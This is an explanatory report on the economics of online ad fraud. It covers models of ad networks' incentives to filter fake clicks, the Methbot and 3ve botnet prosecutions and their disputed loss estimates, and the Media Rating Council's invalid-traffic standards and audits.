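Wilbur makes an exception for some advertisers who aim for direct results, buy their own ads and try to measure the extra sales those ads produce. An online shop that tracks its purchases might well notice that clicks from one network rarely lead to a sale, and bid less there. A car maker that wants people to remember its name has much less evidence for judging a network. The argument that networks will filter fraud out of self-interest is therefore strongest where buyers can compare sales per dollar across networks.

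Even these buyers have incomplete information. A shop might notice worse results without knowing whether fraud or a dull ad caused them. It could also lower its bids by the right amount on average and still not reward a particular network for improving its filter. A network deciding whether to pay for a better filter needs that reward, because otherwise its competitors share the benefit of advertisers' greater confidence.

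### Who settles a disputed click

Advertisers can also check clicks themselves. *Can Payment-per-Click Induce Improvements in Click Fraud Identification Technologies?* (Chen, Jacob and colleagues, 2015) models what happens when both the advertiser and the ad network do so. The network first sorts the clicks into valid and fraudulent. The advertiser then examines them with its own technology, and if the two disagree, the network investigates further and makes the final decision. The advertiser pays only for clicks that both accept or that the investigation finds valid.

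The network and the advertiser each decide how good their technology should be, and neither can observe the other's choice, so either can use worse technology without the other knowing. Economists call this double moral hazard. The price per click can be set so that both sides maintain a given standard. But Chen, Jacob and colleagues found that it doesn't lead either side to improve on that standard independently when investigating disputes is expensive. They think it probably is expensive, because the work is complex and needs human experts.

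Their later summary of this line of work describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, each side gains $10 if both improve their technology. If only one improves, it loses $5 and the other gains $15. Each side does better by not improving, whatever the other does, so neither improves and both miss out on the $10.

Handing disputes to a third party can break the deadlock. In the model, this can also lead the network and the advertiser to improve their own technologies, so an outside investigator may raise standards even for clicks that nobody disputes. This investigator rules on individual clicks, unlike Wilbur and Zhu's auditor, who inspects the filters.

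*The Effect of Fraud Investigation Cost on Pay-Per-Click Advertising*, by the same four researchers, finds that an ad network does better by leaving the advertiser to pay for fraud investigations only when the network's own detection technology is expensive. When the technology is cheaper, the network earns more by paying for the investigations itself, because it can then charge more per click. A high price gives the advertiser a reason to check carefully, since every fake click it misses costs more. If the advertiser also had to pay for investigations, the wish to avoid disputes would already make it check carefully, so a lower price would be enough. The network would save the investigator's fee but lose more than that each month from the lower price.

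Both papers assume that the investigator is neutral and that the two sides know how accurate it is. They therefore don't address what happens if the investigator depends on one side for future work.

### Why stricter filters may need higher pay

Most of the models so far treat filtering as a technical choice. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, *Management Science*, 2026) models it together with how much the ad network pays publishers. The two choices affect each other because pay attracts both honest publishers and fraudsters.

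The ad network in the model whitelists well-known, reputable publishers, whose traffic it does not filter, and bars known fraudsters. It rates every other publisher as honest or malicious, sometimes wrongly, and chooses a rate of pay and a filter setting for each of these two groups.

1. Honest publishers join if the pay is good enough after the filter has wrongly rejected some of their traffic.
2. Malicious publishers decide how much traffic to fake.
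3. Advertisers compare the valid traffic they received with the traffic they paid for, and adjust what they are willing to pay.

Advertisers can judge the network's traffic as a whole but not each publisher's. Chen, Kumar and Ray argue that this matches how ad networks work, since the networks usually report results in aggregate and match ads to websites automatically.

The amount of traffic that a malicious publisher fakes is

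*x* = *p* × (1 − *s*(1 + *w*)) ÷ 2*c*

where *p* is the pay per unit of charged traffic and *s* is the share of fake traffic that the filter catches. The penalty for each unit caught is *w* times the pay, and *c* measures how quickly the cost of faking traffic rises. Fraud therefore increases with pay and decreases with strictness. A network can discourage it by paying less or by filtering more, but both also drive away honest publishers.

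The online supplement gives two examples that differ only in the quality of the detection technology. The table shows the results for both groups of publishers. The rates of wrongly rejected traffic and the total fake traffic were calculated from the paper's formulas. The units are arbitrary, and a unit of valid traffic is worth 2 to advertisers.

| | Weaker technology | Better technology |
|---|---|---|
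| Fake traffic caught, publishers rated honest | 0% | 76% |
| Fake traffic caught, publishers rated malicious | 17% | 83% |
| Valid traffic wrongly rejected, publishers rated honest | 0% | 25% |
| Valid traffic wrongly rejected, publishers rated malicious | 11% | 28% |
| Pay per charged unit, publishers rated honest | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| Pay per charged unit, publishers rated malicious | 0.32 | 0.62 |
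| Honest publishers who join, if rated honest | 68% | 77% |
| Honest publishers who join, if rated malicious | 29% | 43% |
| Total fake traffic | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Network's profit | 3.47 | 3.61 |

With the weaker technology, the network doesn't filter traffic from publishers it rates as honest. The filter would reject too much valid traffic for the fraud it caught, so the network relies on low pay to keep fraud down. With the better technology, it filters heavily, and fake traffic falls by about 70%. But the filter also rejects a quarter of the valid traffic from publishers it rates as honest. If their pay had stayed at 0.68, only 50% of the honest publishers in that group would have joined, down from 68%. So the network raises their pay to 1.05, slightly more than the 1.00 it pays whitelisted publishers, whose traffic it never rejects.

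The network can pay publishers more because the filter now limits fraud, as low pay did before. In George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*, an article about the research, Chen explains that no network can stop every fake visit, and that one that tries will reject a lot of genuine traffic. Higher pay compensates honest publishers for the genuine visits that the filter rejects.

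Pay rises as filtering technology improves, but beyond a certain quality it falls, presumably because the filter makes fewer mistakes that need compensation. Pay can also rise when fraudsters get better at faking traffic, since the network may again have to filter more strictly and compensate for it. Chen, Kumar and Ray establish these results by finding numerical cases where they hold. These cases show that a network can have good reason to raise both strictness and pay, but not how often real networks are in that position.

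Profit rises by only about 4% between the two columns, while fake traffic falls by 70%. The network wouldn't pay for the better technology if it cost more than that gain, however much the drop in fraud was worth to others.

### When removing bad publishers backfires

Chen, Kumar and Ray find that an ad network can end up with more fraud after it expels fraudulent publishers. With fewer of them left, the network has less need for a strict filter, which annoys honest publishers, and less need to keep pay low. The remaining fraudsters then face a weaker filter and earn more from every fake visit.

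An example with invented numbers, using the formula above, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has 100 malicious publishers, pays 1.00 and catches 80% of fake traffic. With *w* at 0.05, *c* at 0.5 and traffic counted in thousands of visits, each publisher fakes 160 visits, for a total of 16,000. If the network then expels 40 of these publishers, relaxes its filter to catch 60% and raises pay to 1.10, each of the remaining 60 fakes 407 visits, and the total rises to about 24,400.

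If the network had left its filter and pay alone, the total would have fallen to 9,600. The danger therefore comes from the network loosening its filter afterwards, which a commitment to keep the filter as strict as before would prevent. An outsider could check that commitment only by seeing the filter's settings or testing what it catches. The number of expelled publishers is weak evidence of whether fraud has fallen.

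Removing malicious publishers can also lower the network's profit. In the model, these publishers attract some real visitors, and the network keeps part of the penalties it imposes on the publishers. A network might therefore hesitate to expel a publisher with some real traffic, even if it knows about the fraud.

According to the supplement, the network and its publishers also earn more when advertisers overestimate the traffic's value and less when they underestimate it. The network therefore has a reason to correct advertisers who underestimate the traffic, but little reason to correct those who overestimate it. In the George Mason University article, Chen advises advertisers to audit performance with third-party tools instead of relying on the network's own reports.

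### How and when publishers receive their money

How publishers are paid affects click fraud, as does how much they are paid. Wilbur and Zhu compare paying publishers a fixed sum per click with paying them a share of what the advertiser pays. When advertisers respond to fake clicks by lowering their bids, a publisher on a fixed sum loses nothing, while one on a revenue share loses income and so fakes fewer clicks. This deterrent is weak when an ad appears on thousands of sites, because one publisher's fraud hardly changes the bid.

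Wilbur and Zhu proposed letting advertisers bid separately for each website, so that a fraudulent site would drive down its own price. Chen, Kumar and Ray consider this infeasible on networks that match ads to sites automatically. Google tried a related approach called smart pricing, which adjusted payments according to how well a publisher's traffic performed. According to Chen, Kumar and Ray, it had limited success, partly because it applied to a publisher's whole account and so penalized good sites along with bad ones.

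Another option is to pay later. Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, studied affiliates, websites that earn a commission for sending customers to a shop. Small affiliates are hard to supervise, and suing one that cheats may recover nothing. But affiliates are paid only after they do the work, so a shop or network that waits longer to pay has more time to discover fraud and can punish it by withholding the money.

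Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fraudster spends $500 to fake $1,000 in commissions. If the network pays after one month and has a 10% chance of catching the fraud by then, the fraudster can expect to receive $900, for a profit of $400. If the network waits four months and the chance rises to 60%, the expected payment falls to $400, for a loss of $100. An honest affiliate also dislikes waiting but is confident of getting the money, so a modest bonus will make up for the delay. Edelman's *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* explains that delay therefore hurts bad affiliates more than good ones.

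Edelman estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of fraud by delaying payments, without reducing its profit. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* puts the delay at two to four months and says that the network had 4,357 affiliates in 2007. The network did not test the estimate by trying the delay. Delaying payments works only if the fraud is discovered in the meantime, so it would not stop fake traffic that is still unrecognized after four months. Some honest affiliates may also need the cash too urgently to wait for a bonus.

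Late payment is attractive for ad networks because it makes refunds cheaper. A network that discovers fraud before paying the publisher can return the advertiser's money without having to recover it from anyone. But it would need to return all of the money, because keeping any of it would give the network a new reason to accuse honest publishers of fraud.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

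The models differ more in their assumptions about how advertisers respond to filtering than in their assumptions about networks' motives. If advertisers notice that a network is cleaner and pay it more, filtering can be profitable. If they don't, the network bears the cost alone. To test this, someone who manages many advertisers' accounts could independently estimate each advertiser's share of fake clicks and tell a random half of them the result. If Wilbur and Zhu's model of known fraud is right, advertisers who learn that 20% of their clicks are fake should lower their bids by about 20%. A network could run the opposite test by improving its filter for some advertisers and seeing whether their bids rise enough to make up for the clicks it no longer charges for.

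Evidence on where networks filter would test the more troubling prediction, that a search engine may filter fraud less strictly in uncompetitive auctions. With the search engine's permission, an auditor could send identical fake clicks to ads on branded and generic search terms and count how many the search engine billed for each. Comparing fraud rates on the two kinds of terms wouldn't be enough, because fraudsters may prefer one kind. Wilbur and Zhu foresaw that ordinary data would be difficult to use, because an advertiser could also have detected any fraud that a researcher can detect, and the search engine may already have refunded it. They suggested running an experiment or using records from a company that had never looked for fraud.

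A researcher could test Chen, Kumar and Ray's model with records from an ad network that had just expelled many publishers. The records would need to cover the network's filter settings, its pay rates and the amount of fake traffic per remaining publisher, before and after the expulsions. The pay rates may be public, but outsiders rarely see the filter settings or the amount of fake traffic.

Even the companies in the chain hold only fragments of this evidence. eWeek's *Ad Networks a Digital Paradise for Cyber-Criminals, Researchers Find* describes a click fraud study in which researchers had to combine a "hodgepodge of data sources" to trace payments. They concluded that no single party comes close to seeing who receives what for any given click. They also found that smart pricing reduced the cost of fraudulent clicks without eliminating the fraud. Testing these models properly would require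 joining the network's billing and filter records to the advertisers' sales records, and the network has little reason to allow that if it expects the result to cost it money.

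## Methbot and 3ve: who paid for the botnet investigations

Two US criminal cases brought together some of the records that ad companies normally keep private. The cases concerned Methbot, a scheme that ran from 2014 to 2016, and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), which ran until October 2018. In both schemes, machines viewed ads on fake copies of well-known websites. Prosecutors obtained the Methbot group's own revenue records, which can be compared with a detection company's public estimate.

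### How the schemes earned money

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, ran Methbot through an ad network called Media Methane. Other ad networks paid Media Methane to place ads, mostly video ads, on publishers' websites. Zhukov instead used rented servers to view the ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) describes the process.

1. A server loaded a mostly blank page under the web address of a well-known publisher.
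2. The page offered its ad space for auction, as a real publisher's page would.
3. The server played the winning ad while software imitated mouse movements, scrolling and a Facebook login.
4. The advertiser's money passed along the usual chain of intermediaries, less their fees, to Media Methane.

Traffic from data centres looks suspicious, so Zhukov's group leased hundreds of thousands of IP addresses and falsely registered them as belonging to home internet providers.

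3ve had three parts, according to *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) by Google and White Ops, a New York company that sold bot detection. One part opened hidden browsers on home computers infected with malware. The other two ran bots in data centres and disguised where the traffic came from. Many of the home computers caught the malware from misleading ads on websites such as Pornhub, as BuzzFeed News reported, so the ad industry also helped to spread the botnet.

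The criminal charges over 3ve covered the part that used home computers. Its leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov, also owned an ad network and had helped Methbot's programmers evade detection. So in both schemes, an intermediary knew the visitors were machines because it was supplying them.

### $5 million a day, or $7 million in all

White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016 and estimated that it was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. According to Krebs on Security (2016), White Ops multiplied the number of fake video views Methbot could deliver by an assumed price of $13 per thousand, which gave a range of $2.6 million to $5.2 million. That range implies 200 million to 400 million paid views a day.

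Prosecutors later put the loss at more than $7 million over 27 months. At the rate White Ops reported, Methbot would have taken that much in less than three days. The table compares White Ops' figures, as reported by Krebs on Security and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Criminals Rake in Millions Per Day in Video Ad Impressions*, with those in the indictment and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (2021).

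| | White Ops, 2016 | Indictment, 2018 | Sentencing, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 800 to 1,200 | over 1,900 | over 2,000 |
| IP addresses | over 570,000 | over 650,000 | over 765,000 |
| Publishers' domains imitated | 6,111 | over 5,000 | over 6,000 |
| Advertisers' loss | $3–5 million a day | over $7 million in total | over $7 million in total |

White Ops described Methbot's machinery well and, if anything, underestimated its size, but it overestimated the revenue. On one day in October 2016, Methbot's control panel recorded 442 million bid requests, 16 million fake views and $56,000 in revenue. Fewer than 4% of the requests led to a view, and each thousand views earned $3.50. White Ops had assumed at least 12 times as many views and a price of $13 per thousand, almost four times the actual figure. Intermediaries' fees explain part of the price difference, since the $13 was meant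 to be what advertisers paid.

Zhukov's sales pitch also supports the lower figures. Ten days before White Ops published, he offered a potential partner 20 million to 50 million views a day, and a seller has little reason to understate supply.

The prosecutors' total has weaknesses too. The trial judge settled on $7.6 million, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Zhukov* (2023). That figure came from Google's calculations of what advertisers had paid for ads shown to Methbot's IP addresses. Google could see its own sales better than other companies', so the true loss may have been higher. Zhukov argued that it was lower because some of the addresses belonged to others. The appeals court replied that the loss would exceed a $3.5 million sentencing threshold even if two thirds of the addresses were not his. But a third of $7.6 million is about $2.5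 million, so this holds only if the remaining addresses carried more than a third of the traffic. Neither objection brings the loss close to millions of dollars a day.

People in the industry suspected as much within days. AdExchanger's *Exchanges Downplay Methbot’s Impact, But The Fallout Will Extend Into 2017* collected figures from companies that had checked their own logs. The exchange AppNexus found less than $500 in transactions, Index Exchange found 14 ad views, and the buying platform DataXu found about $700 a day. Companies with worse results could say nothing, so these figures probably make the industry look better than it was. AdExchanger also reported a rough estimate, based on figures pooled by people in the industry, that put the loss at $25,000 to $250,000 a day. The control panel's $56,000 falls within that range.

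### What a detection company gains from a large estimate

White Ops had about 60 employees when it published the Methbot report, while its competitor Integral Ad Science had 450. Digiday's *The fraud fighter* describes how White Ops used research to attract customers, which its chief executive, Michael Tiffany, called "substantive marketing". Its 2014 report with the ANA had estimated the cost of ad fraud at $6.3 billion and brought in business. After The New York Times and CNN covered the Methbot report, Tiffany expected business to increase again.

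White Ops had reason to prefer a high estimate, because a large figure gets more press coverage and because the company, like Click Forensics with its click-fraud rates, also sold the remedy. That doesn't show that it exaggerated on purpose. It disclosed its assumptions and published the list of IP addresses, so the exchanges could check their exposure. Tiffany also argued that advertisers' payments clear much later than ad views, so quick action could stop a lot of the money from reaching the fraudsters. That is a good argument for publishing the list, but it doesn't make the estimate a better measure of what Methbot was earning.

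The critics also had interests. Integral Ad Science, which nicknamed the report "Mehbot", and Protected Media both competed with White Ops. Protected Media's blog published Zac (2017), *Was Methbot's Financial Impact Grossly Exaggerated?*, which quotes Mike Zaneis, head of the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an anti-fraud body for the ad industry, as saying "It was not millions of dollars a day, Not a chance." Zaneis's group represented ad companies but was also working with White Ops on Methbot, so his criticism is more persuasive than a competitor's.

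Ashley Ashford of Telemetry, a company that checked ad traffic, made a more serious accusation against an exchange. Ashford told AdExchanger that Telemetry had been filtering Methbot since at least April 2016 and had sent a "major exchange" daily logs of the invalid addresses. According to Ashford, the exchange said it couldn't block them. Ashford didn't name the exchange, so outsiders can't check the story. If it is true, the exchange had Telemetry's detection results and still didn't act. Better technology would not have helped in that case, because the exchange had too little to gain from using it (*r* was no larger than *f*).

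### Nineteen months of watching 3ve

Google and White Ops came across 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. They began sharing information in early 2017 and contacted the FBI by March. At first they filtered the fake traffic out of the ad systems they owned or worked with, but the operators changed their methods each time.

Within days of White Ops publishing its Methbot report, Zhukov's group deleted more than 120,000 emails and all its messages on its project platform. This showed a risk of going public, and the companies and the FBI kept quiet about 3ve. In August 2017 about 30 people, including competitors in the ad business, met in a secure room in a federal building in Manhattan. The takedown came on 22 October 2018, 19 months after the companies contacted the FBI.

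To keep the investigation secret, Google let 3ve's counterfeit websites earn some revenue, since cutting off all the money would have alerted the operators. It later refunded its partners for the ads. "We actually lose money in this process because we do have to pay out," said Scott Spencer, a Google product manager, who declined to give BuzzFeed News the amount. Google took this loss for an investigation that would largely benefit other companies.

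The security firms Proofpoint and Malwarebytes supplied malware samples and helped work out why they would not at first run on the investigators' computers. The malware scanned each machine for security software, and it carried out ad fraud only with certain internet providers and in certain places. Adobe, Amazon, Facebook, the buying platform The Trade Desk and other ad and security companies also joined the working group. In *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York thanks White Ops, Google and 12 other organizations for their help. The announcement mentions no payment, so these organizations probably did the work at their own expense.

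The FBI took control of 31 internet domains, some of which belonged to a related botnet it discovered during the investigation, and searched 89 servers. The authorities also seized bank accounts in Switzerland and elsewhere. Bid requests from 3ve's home computers fell from about 375,000 a second to almost none within 18 hours.

The published figures for 3ve also differ. Google and White Ops counted up to 700,000 active infections at a time, while prosecutors counted more than 1.7 million infected computers. White Ops used the prosecutors' larger number in its press release. The prosecutors put advertisers' losses at more than $29 million over almost three years. Google and White Ops reported 3 billion to 12 billion bid requests a day, but this time they warned that more requests did not necessarily mean higher charges to advertisers.

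### Why so few companies pay for a takedown

When a platform filters a botnet, it protects its own customers, but the operators can send their traffic elsewhere. Shutting the botnet down protects every advertiser, including those whose platforms did nothing. This protection is a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because each company would rather let others pay.

An advertiser has little reason to investigate alone. According to the indictment, hundreds of brands and agencies paid for Methbot's traffic. If there were 500, they lost an average of about $14,000 each over more than two years, far less than an international investigation costs.

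A large platform gains more from a takedown, but often not enough to justify funding one alone. In an invented example, a takedown costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of fraud, 30% of it on one platform. To cover the cost alone, that platform would need a net gain of at least 67 cents for every dollar of fraud removed from its own system (*r* − *f* of at least 0.67). Its competitors carry the other 70% of the fraud and would benefit without paying. Sharing the cost within a group lowers this threshold, but each member would still do better by staying out if the takedown went ahead anyway.

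The companies that took part gained publicity. White Ops announced that it had "dismantled" 3ve with Google and other partners, and a sponsored Built In article, *How White Ops brought down one of the most widespread bots* (2019), featured the company. Google could show that it was fighting fraud a month after Senator Mark Warner had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the problem and look closely at companies like Google. We don't know how many customers either company won as a result. But because only the companies that took part could claim credit, they had a private reason to do work that helped everyone.

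Ads.txt offered a cheap defence that required no investigation. It is a public file in which a publisher lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. In early 2018, Google and White Ops found that about 80% of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers missing from those lists. If every buyer had rejected such sellers, most of 3ve's bid requests would have failed, at least until the operators adapted. The standard was still new, but buying platforms could already have applied it without deciding whether any visitor was human.

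### Who got money back

Intermediaries refunded some advertisers. Bjorke (2018), in *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation*, says that Google credited advertisers but doesn't give a total. Google was also working with selling platforms to refund advertisers for invalid traffic detected up to 30 days after the monthly bill. Those refunds would not cover fraud detected later, and 3ve ran for almost three years.

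The courts recovered a good deal of money from the fraudsters. A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021 on four counts of fraud, money laundering and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, about half of the estimated loss. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture in 2023. Ovsyannikov and a colleague pleaded guilty in the 3ve case. In May 2022 Switzerland transferred $15.1 million of 3ve's proceeds, about half of the alleged loss, to the US government.

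Forfeited money goes to the government first. The Justice Department can pass it on to victims, but *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2022) doesn't mention repaying advertisers. It also says the fraud diverted money from real publishers. They would find it even harder than advertisers to prove what they had lost.

Forfeiture from the fraudsters also doesn't recover the fees that intermediaries earned. Zhukov's 75% share of Methbot's proceeds came to more than $4.8 million, so the group received at least $6.4 million. The loss was $7.6 million, which leaves up to about $1.2 million for the intermediaries. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different records. Whether an advertiser got its part of those fees back depended on each intermediary's refund policy.

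### After the takedowns

The fall in 3ve's bid requests shows that the takedown stopped that botnet, at least at first, but not whether advertisers bought fewer fake views overall. Shailin Dhar, head of the ad measurement company Method Media Intelligence, doubted that they did. "There're a hundred other traffic networks" ready to replace the one that closed, he said in AdExchanger's *Conviction Of Russian Ad Fraudster Sets Precedent* (2021). White Ops, by then renamed HUMAN, said in the same article that prosecutions made fraud harder and more expensive. Both companies sold anti-fraud services, and neither offered a measurement. One test would be to track the price of bot traffic before and after a takedown. If Dhar is right that other networks are ready to take over, the price should hardly move.

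Dhar also criticized the choice of targets. Prosecutors had gone after Eastern European groups as a cybersecurity threat, while larger sellers of fake traffic operated in the United States. Dhar wanted more civil lawsuits because they could recover advertisers' money.

In July 2025 Google sued the unidentified operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, in a federal court in New York. Google had investigated the botnet with HUMAN and the security company Trend Micro, and said more than ten million devices were infected. A court order can help cut off a botnet's servers and domains even when nobody knows who the defendants are, but it is unlikely to recover much money from them.

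Private companies played a leading part in exposing all three botnets. These examples may overstate how often companies start such cases, since those that sell security have good reason to publicize the botnets they find. Still, these investigations depended on a company deciding that a botnet was worth its time, and a scheme that stays small on every platform may never seem worth investigating.

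## The industry's invalid-traffic standards

Botnet takedowns are rare, and the companies that measure advertising do the routine work of removing machine visits from ad counts. The Media Rating Council (MRC), which does no measurement itself, writes the standards that many of these companies follow and decides which of their products to accredit.

The MRC dates from the early 1960s, when a US House committee investigated the accuracy of broadcast ratings. *Explaining Media Rating Council* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the committee preferred self-regulation with independent audits to government oversight, and that the industry responded by setting up the MRC's predecessor. About 110 products now hold MRC accreditation.

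### Who pays for the audits and who reads them

No law requires a measurement company to seek accreditation, according to a description of the process published by the House Oversight Committee (2012). A company that applies goes through five steps.

1. It discloses its methods, including how it filters invalid traffic.
2. The MRC picks an independent accounting firm to audit it. The company pays, and Rijo puts the cost for large operations as high as hundreds of thousands of dollars.
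3. The auditors inspect its code and test its systems in live use.
4. MRC members read the audit report and vote, first in a committee for that medium and then as a full board (one vote per membership, according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*).
5. If the vote succeeds, the company may put the MRC's logo on the audited product. It needs a new audit every year to keep it.

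The audited company pays for the audit but can't choose the auditor. The board of the Media Rating Council (MRC) reserved that choice for the MRC in *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008). An accounting firm that wants more of this work has to satisfy the MRC, so it has less reason to be lenient with the company that pays it.

The Media Rating Council (MRC) board has about 170 members from broadcasters, publishers, internet companies, agencies, advertisers and trade associations, according to the council's *Membership* page. Companies that sell ads can join and vote on accrediting the vendors that check those ads, but companies that only measure can't join, so a specialist vendor has no vote on its own accreditation. The watchdog group Check My Ads (2026) notes that members of the ANA and of the 4As, the ad agencies' trade association, sit on the MRC's executive committee, and that both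 associations helped create another self-regulator, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG). Both associations represent the buying side, so this overlap is not evidence that sellers control the MRC.

Only the audited company, the accounting firm and members of the Media Rating Council (MRC) may read the audit reports, according to the MRC's *Audit and Accreditation Process*. Customers receive a description of the method, and everyone else sees only the accreditation logo. Agencies that belong to the MRC may not share audit findings with non-members, according to its *Benefits of Membership*. A small advertiser that isn't a member could therefore hire an agency that knows a vendor's weaknesses but isn't allowed to disclose them.

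### Two lists of known machines

Much of the filtering relies on two shared lists. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, owns a list of spiders (crawlers) and bots. The list consists of two text files of user agents, according to ABC UK, a British media auditor. A separate auditing body maintains the files, and a board that includes Google, Adobe, Criteo, Yahoo and the publisher Hearst approves changes.

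TAG's list contains only data-centre IP addresses from which nobody expects human traffic. It began in July 2015 as a pilot that Google proposed and led, according to AdExchanger's *Google Lends Its Data Center Block List To Industry Anti-Fraud Effort*. Google contributed its own blacklist, and Facebook, Yahoo and five other companies also supported the project, as Johnsen (2015) announced in *Working Together to Filter Automated Data-Center Traffic*.

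Shared lists help vendors agree on the count for the same ad. They also let every vendor filter a bot that only one company has found. The Media Rating Council (MRC) encourages vendors to report the bots they find. It lets a vendor use its own list instead if the vendor can show auditors that its list works at least as well. The MRC also requires vendors to filter data-centre addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently produce invalid traffic, and to look for smaller hosts that the lists miss.

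### Two visits under the 2020 standard

Under the 2020 standard, vendors report up to three counts. The gross count includes every view, and the net count excludes general invalid traffic (GIVT). Vendors that also look for sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) report a "total net" count that excludes both. Every accredited service must filter GIVT. The MRC strongly encourages SIVT detection but requires it only in some cases, such as for services that break audiences down by demographic group.

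HTTP Archive, a project that archives web pages, runs a bot that identifies itself with "PTST" in its user agent. The IAB list has included this bot since 2013, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), a reply to *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a report by the ad research company Adalytics.

1. The publisher, the selling platform and the buying platform can each check the user agent against the list and refuse to trade. The MRC doesn't require any of them to do so.
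2. If nobody refuses, the ad appears. The verification vendor's code loads with it and reads the user agent directly, so it doesn't matter what the platforms passed on.
3. The vendor finds "PTST" on the list, leaves the view in the gross count and removes it from the net count.
4. The advertiser's report shows one gross view and no net view. Whether the advertiser pays depends on which count its contract uses.

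Traffic from a bot on a hijacked home computer, like those in 3ve, is much harder to filter out. The bot sends an ordinary browser's user agent from a home IP address, so neither list catches it. The mandatory checks also cover behaviour, such as repeated or implausibly fast actions, and may catch a crudely written bot. If they don't, a vendor that filters only GIVT leaves the bot's view in its net count and still complies with the standard.

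A vendor accredited for SIVT has to look further, for instance by comparing traffic across several campaigns. This can take time, so the MRC allows corrections for up to 14 days after a campaign ends. If the vendor learns to recognize the bot only later, it has to recheck at least the previous 14 days, if it has the data, and consider a longer period for long campaigns. 3ve ran for almost three years, so a 14-day recheck would have missed nearly all of its activity.

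When the vendor receives too little information to judge a view, it has to report the view as unknown and publish a "decision rate", the share of views it could judge. In the MRC's example, a vendor can judge 85 of 100 views, for a decision rate of 85%. If 5 of the 85 are invalid, the vendor reports 5.9% invalid traffic. If 10 of the 15 unknown views also came from machines, the true figure would be 15%, so a low invalid rate means little unless the decision rate is high.

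The MRC bars vendors from describing the traffic that remains after all this filtering as "human", because some machine traffic will have gone undetected.

### Why the MRC doesn't require pre-bid filtering

The MRC's main objection to refusing to serve ads to machines is that a refusal gives information to fraudsters, even though it would make correcting the count unnecessary. A fraudster could send 1,000 visits with simulated mouse movements and 1,000 without. If ads appear only on the visits with mouse movements, the fraudster knows what to fix. If ads appear on all 2,000 and the vendor corrects the count afterwards, the fraudster finds out later and less precisely.

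According to the Media Rating Council, pre-bid filters often have less evidence than code that runs with the ad, because they rely on earlier traffic patterns and whatever the bid request contains. The Council says they can also hide a publisher's invalid traffic, because the automated traffic they block never appears in the post-serve report.

These are good reasons for caution with disguised bots, but much weaker ones for a bot that announces itself, because its operator already knows that it looks like a bot. The MRC accepts that a platform can check the two shared lists before bidding with minimal risk. It adds that platforms often combine the lists with more secret methods in a single decision, which could let a declared bot probe those methods too. That is a reason to keep the list check separate, but it doesn't justify serving the ads. To remedy the missing entries in the post-serve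 report, a platform can simply publish how many requests it refused. The MRC already requires accredited services to disclose such exclusions if they are material.

Google's click filters also let suspect visitors through, but Google handled the billing and did not charge for clicks it had marked as invalid. The MRC's standard does not link filtering to billing in this way.

### What the audits leave out

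The MRC says it doesn't set requirements for billing or have insight into it. Its standard requires vendors to remove known GIVT from "monetized counts", but buyers and sellers can agree to bill from some other count. At the ANA's average price of $8.10 per thousand views, a million gross views cost $8,100. If 100,000 of them came from declared bots, a bill based on the net count would be $7,290. A vendor could report both counts correctly and the advertiser could still pay the higher amount. Adalytics examined invoices and log files and found signs that some advertisers had paid for ads served to declared bots.

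The audits also leave out the platforms' decisions to bid for or serve an ad. For example, Integral Ad Science has won accreditation for a pre-bid service that helps buyers avoid invalid traffic, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Accreditation Updates* (2026). Auditors of such a service check that the vendor's lists are accurate and available. They don't check whether a buying platform compares visitors with those lists or acts on a match, so an accredited service can work as tested without preventing any invalid traffic.

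The MRC issued standards for ad auctions in January 2026. According to TV Technology's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards*, they set a baseline for what sellers disclose about how an auction ranks bids, sets prices and uses minimum prices. This could help an advertiser understand why it paid a given price, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a platform from selling ad views that come from machines.

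Contracts can strengthen a platform's incentive to catch declared bots. Rijo reports that buyers and sellers often make accreditation a condition of billing. If an advertiser pays only for accredited net views, a platform earns nothing from a declared bot but still bears the cost of running the auction. The fee it loses by catching the bot (*f*) falls to zero, and it can avoid the auction cost by checking the list before bidding. However, the same contract gives the platform a reason to prefer a vendor that finds fewer disguised bots, so the advertiser should choose the vendor.

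### A floor for buyers or a shield for sellers

The case for the standards is strongest for known bots. Every accredited vendor has to remove them from its net count, and an auditor the vendor didn't choose tests every year whether it does. An advertiser couldn't check this on its own. Vendors also have to define their counts in the same way, which makes their reports easier to compare than the click-fraud estimates of 2007. The MRC adds that people work more carefully when they know an auditor may review the results, which is plausible, but it offers no measurement of this effect.

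Critics can reply that the logo protects companies that do only what the rules demand. It covers specific metrics in specific settings, such as video views in mobile apps, but a buyer may easily take it as approval of the whole company. Ron Pinelli, a senior vice president at the MRC, conceded part of this in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, writing that the MRC needs to be more explicit about what its accreditations exclude. For instance, accreditation for brand safety on YouTube did not cover the other sites where Google places video ads, and the MRC's public listing didn't say so.

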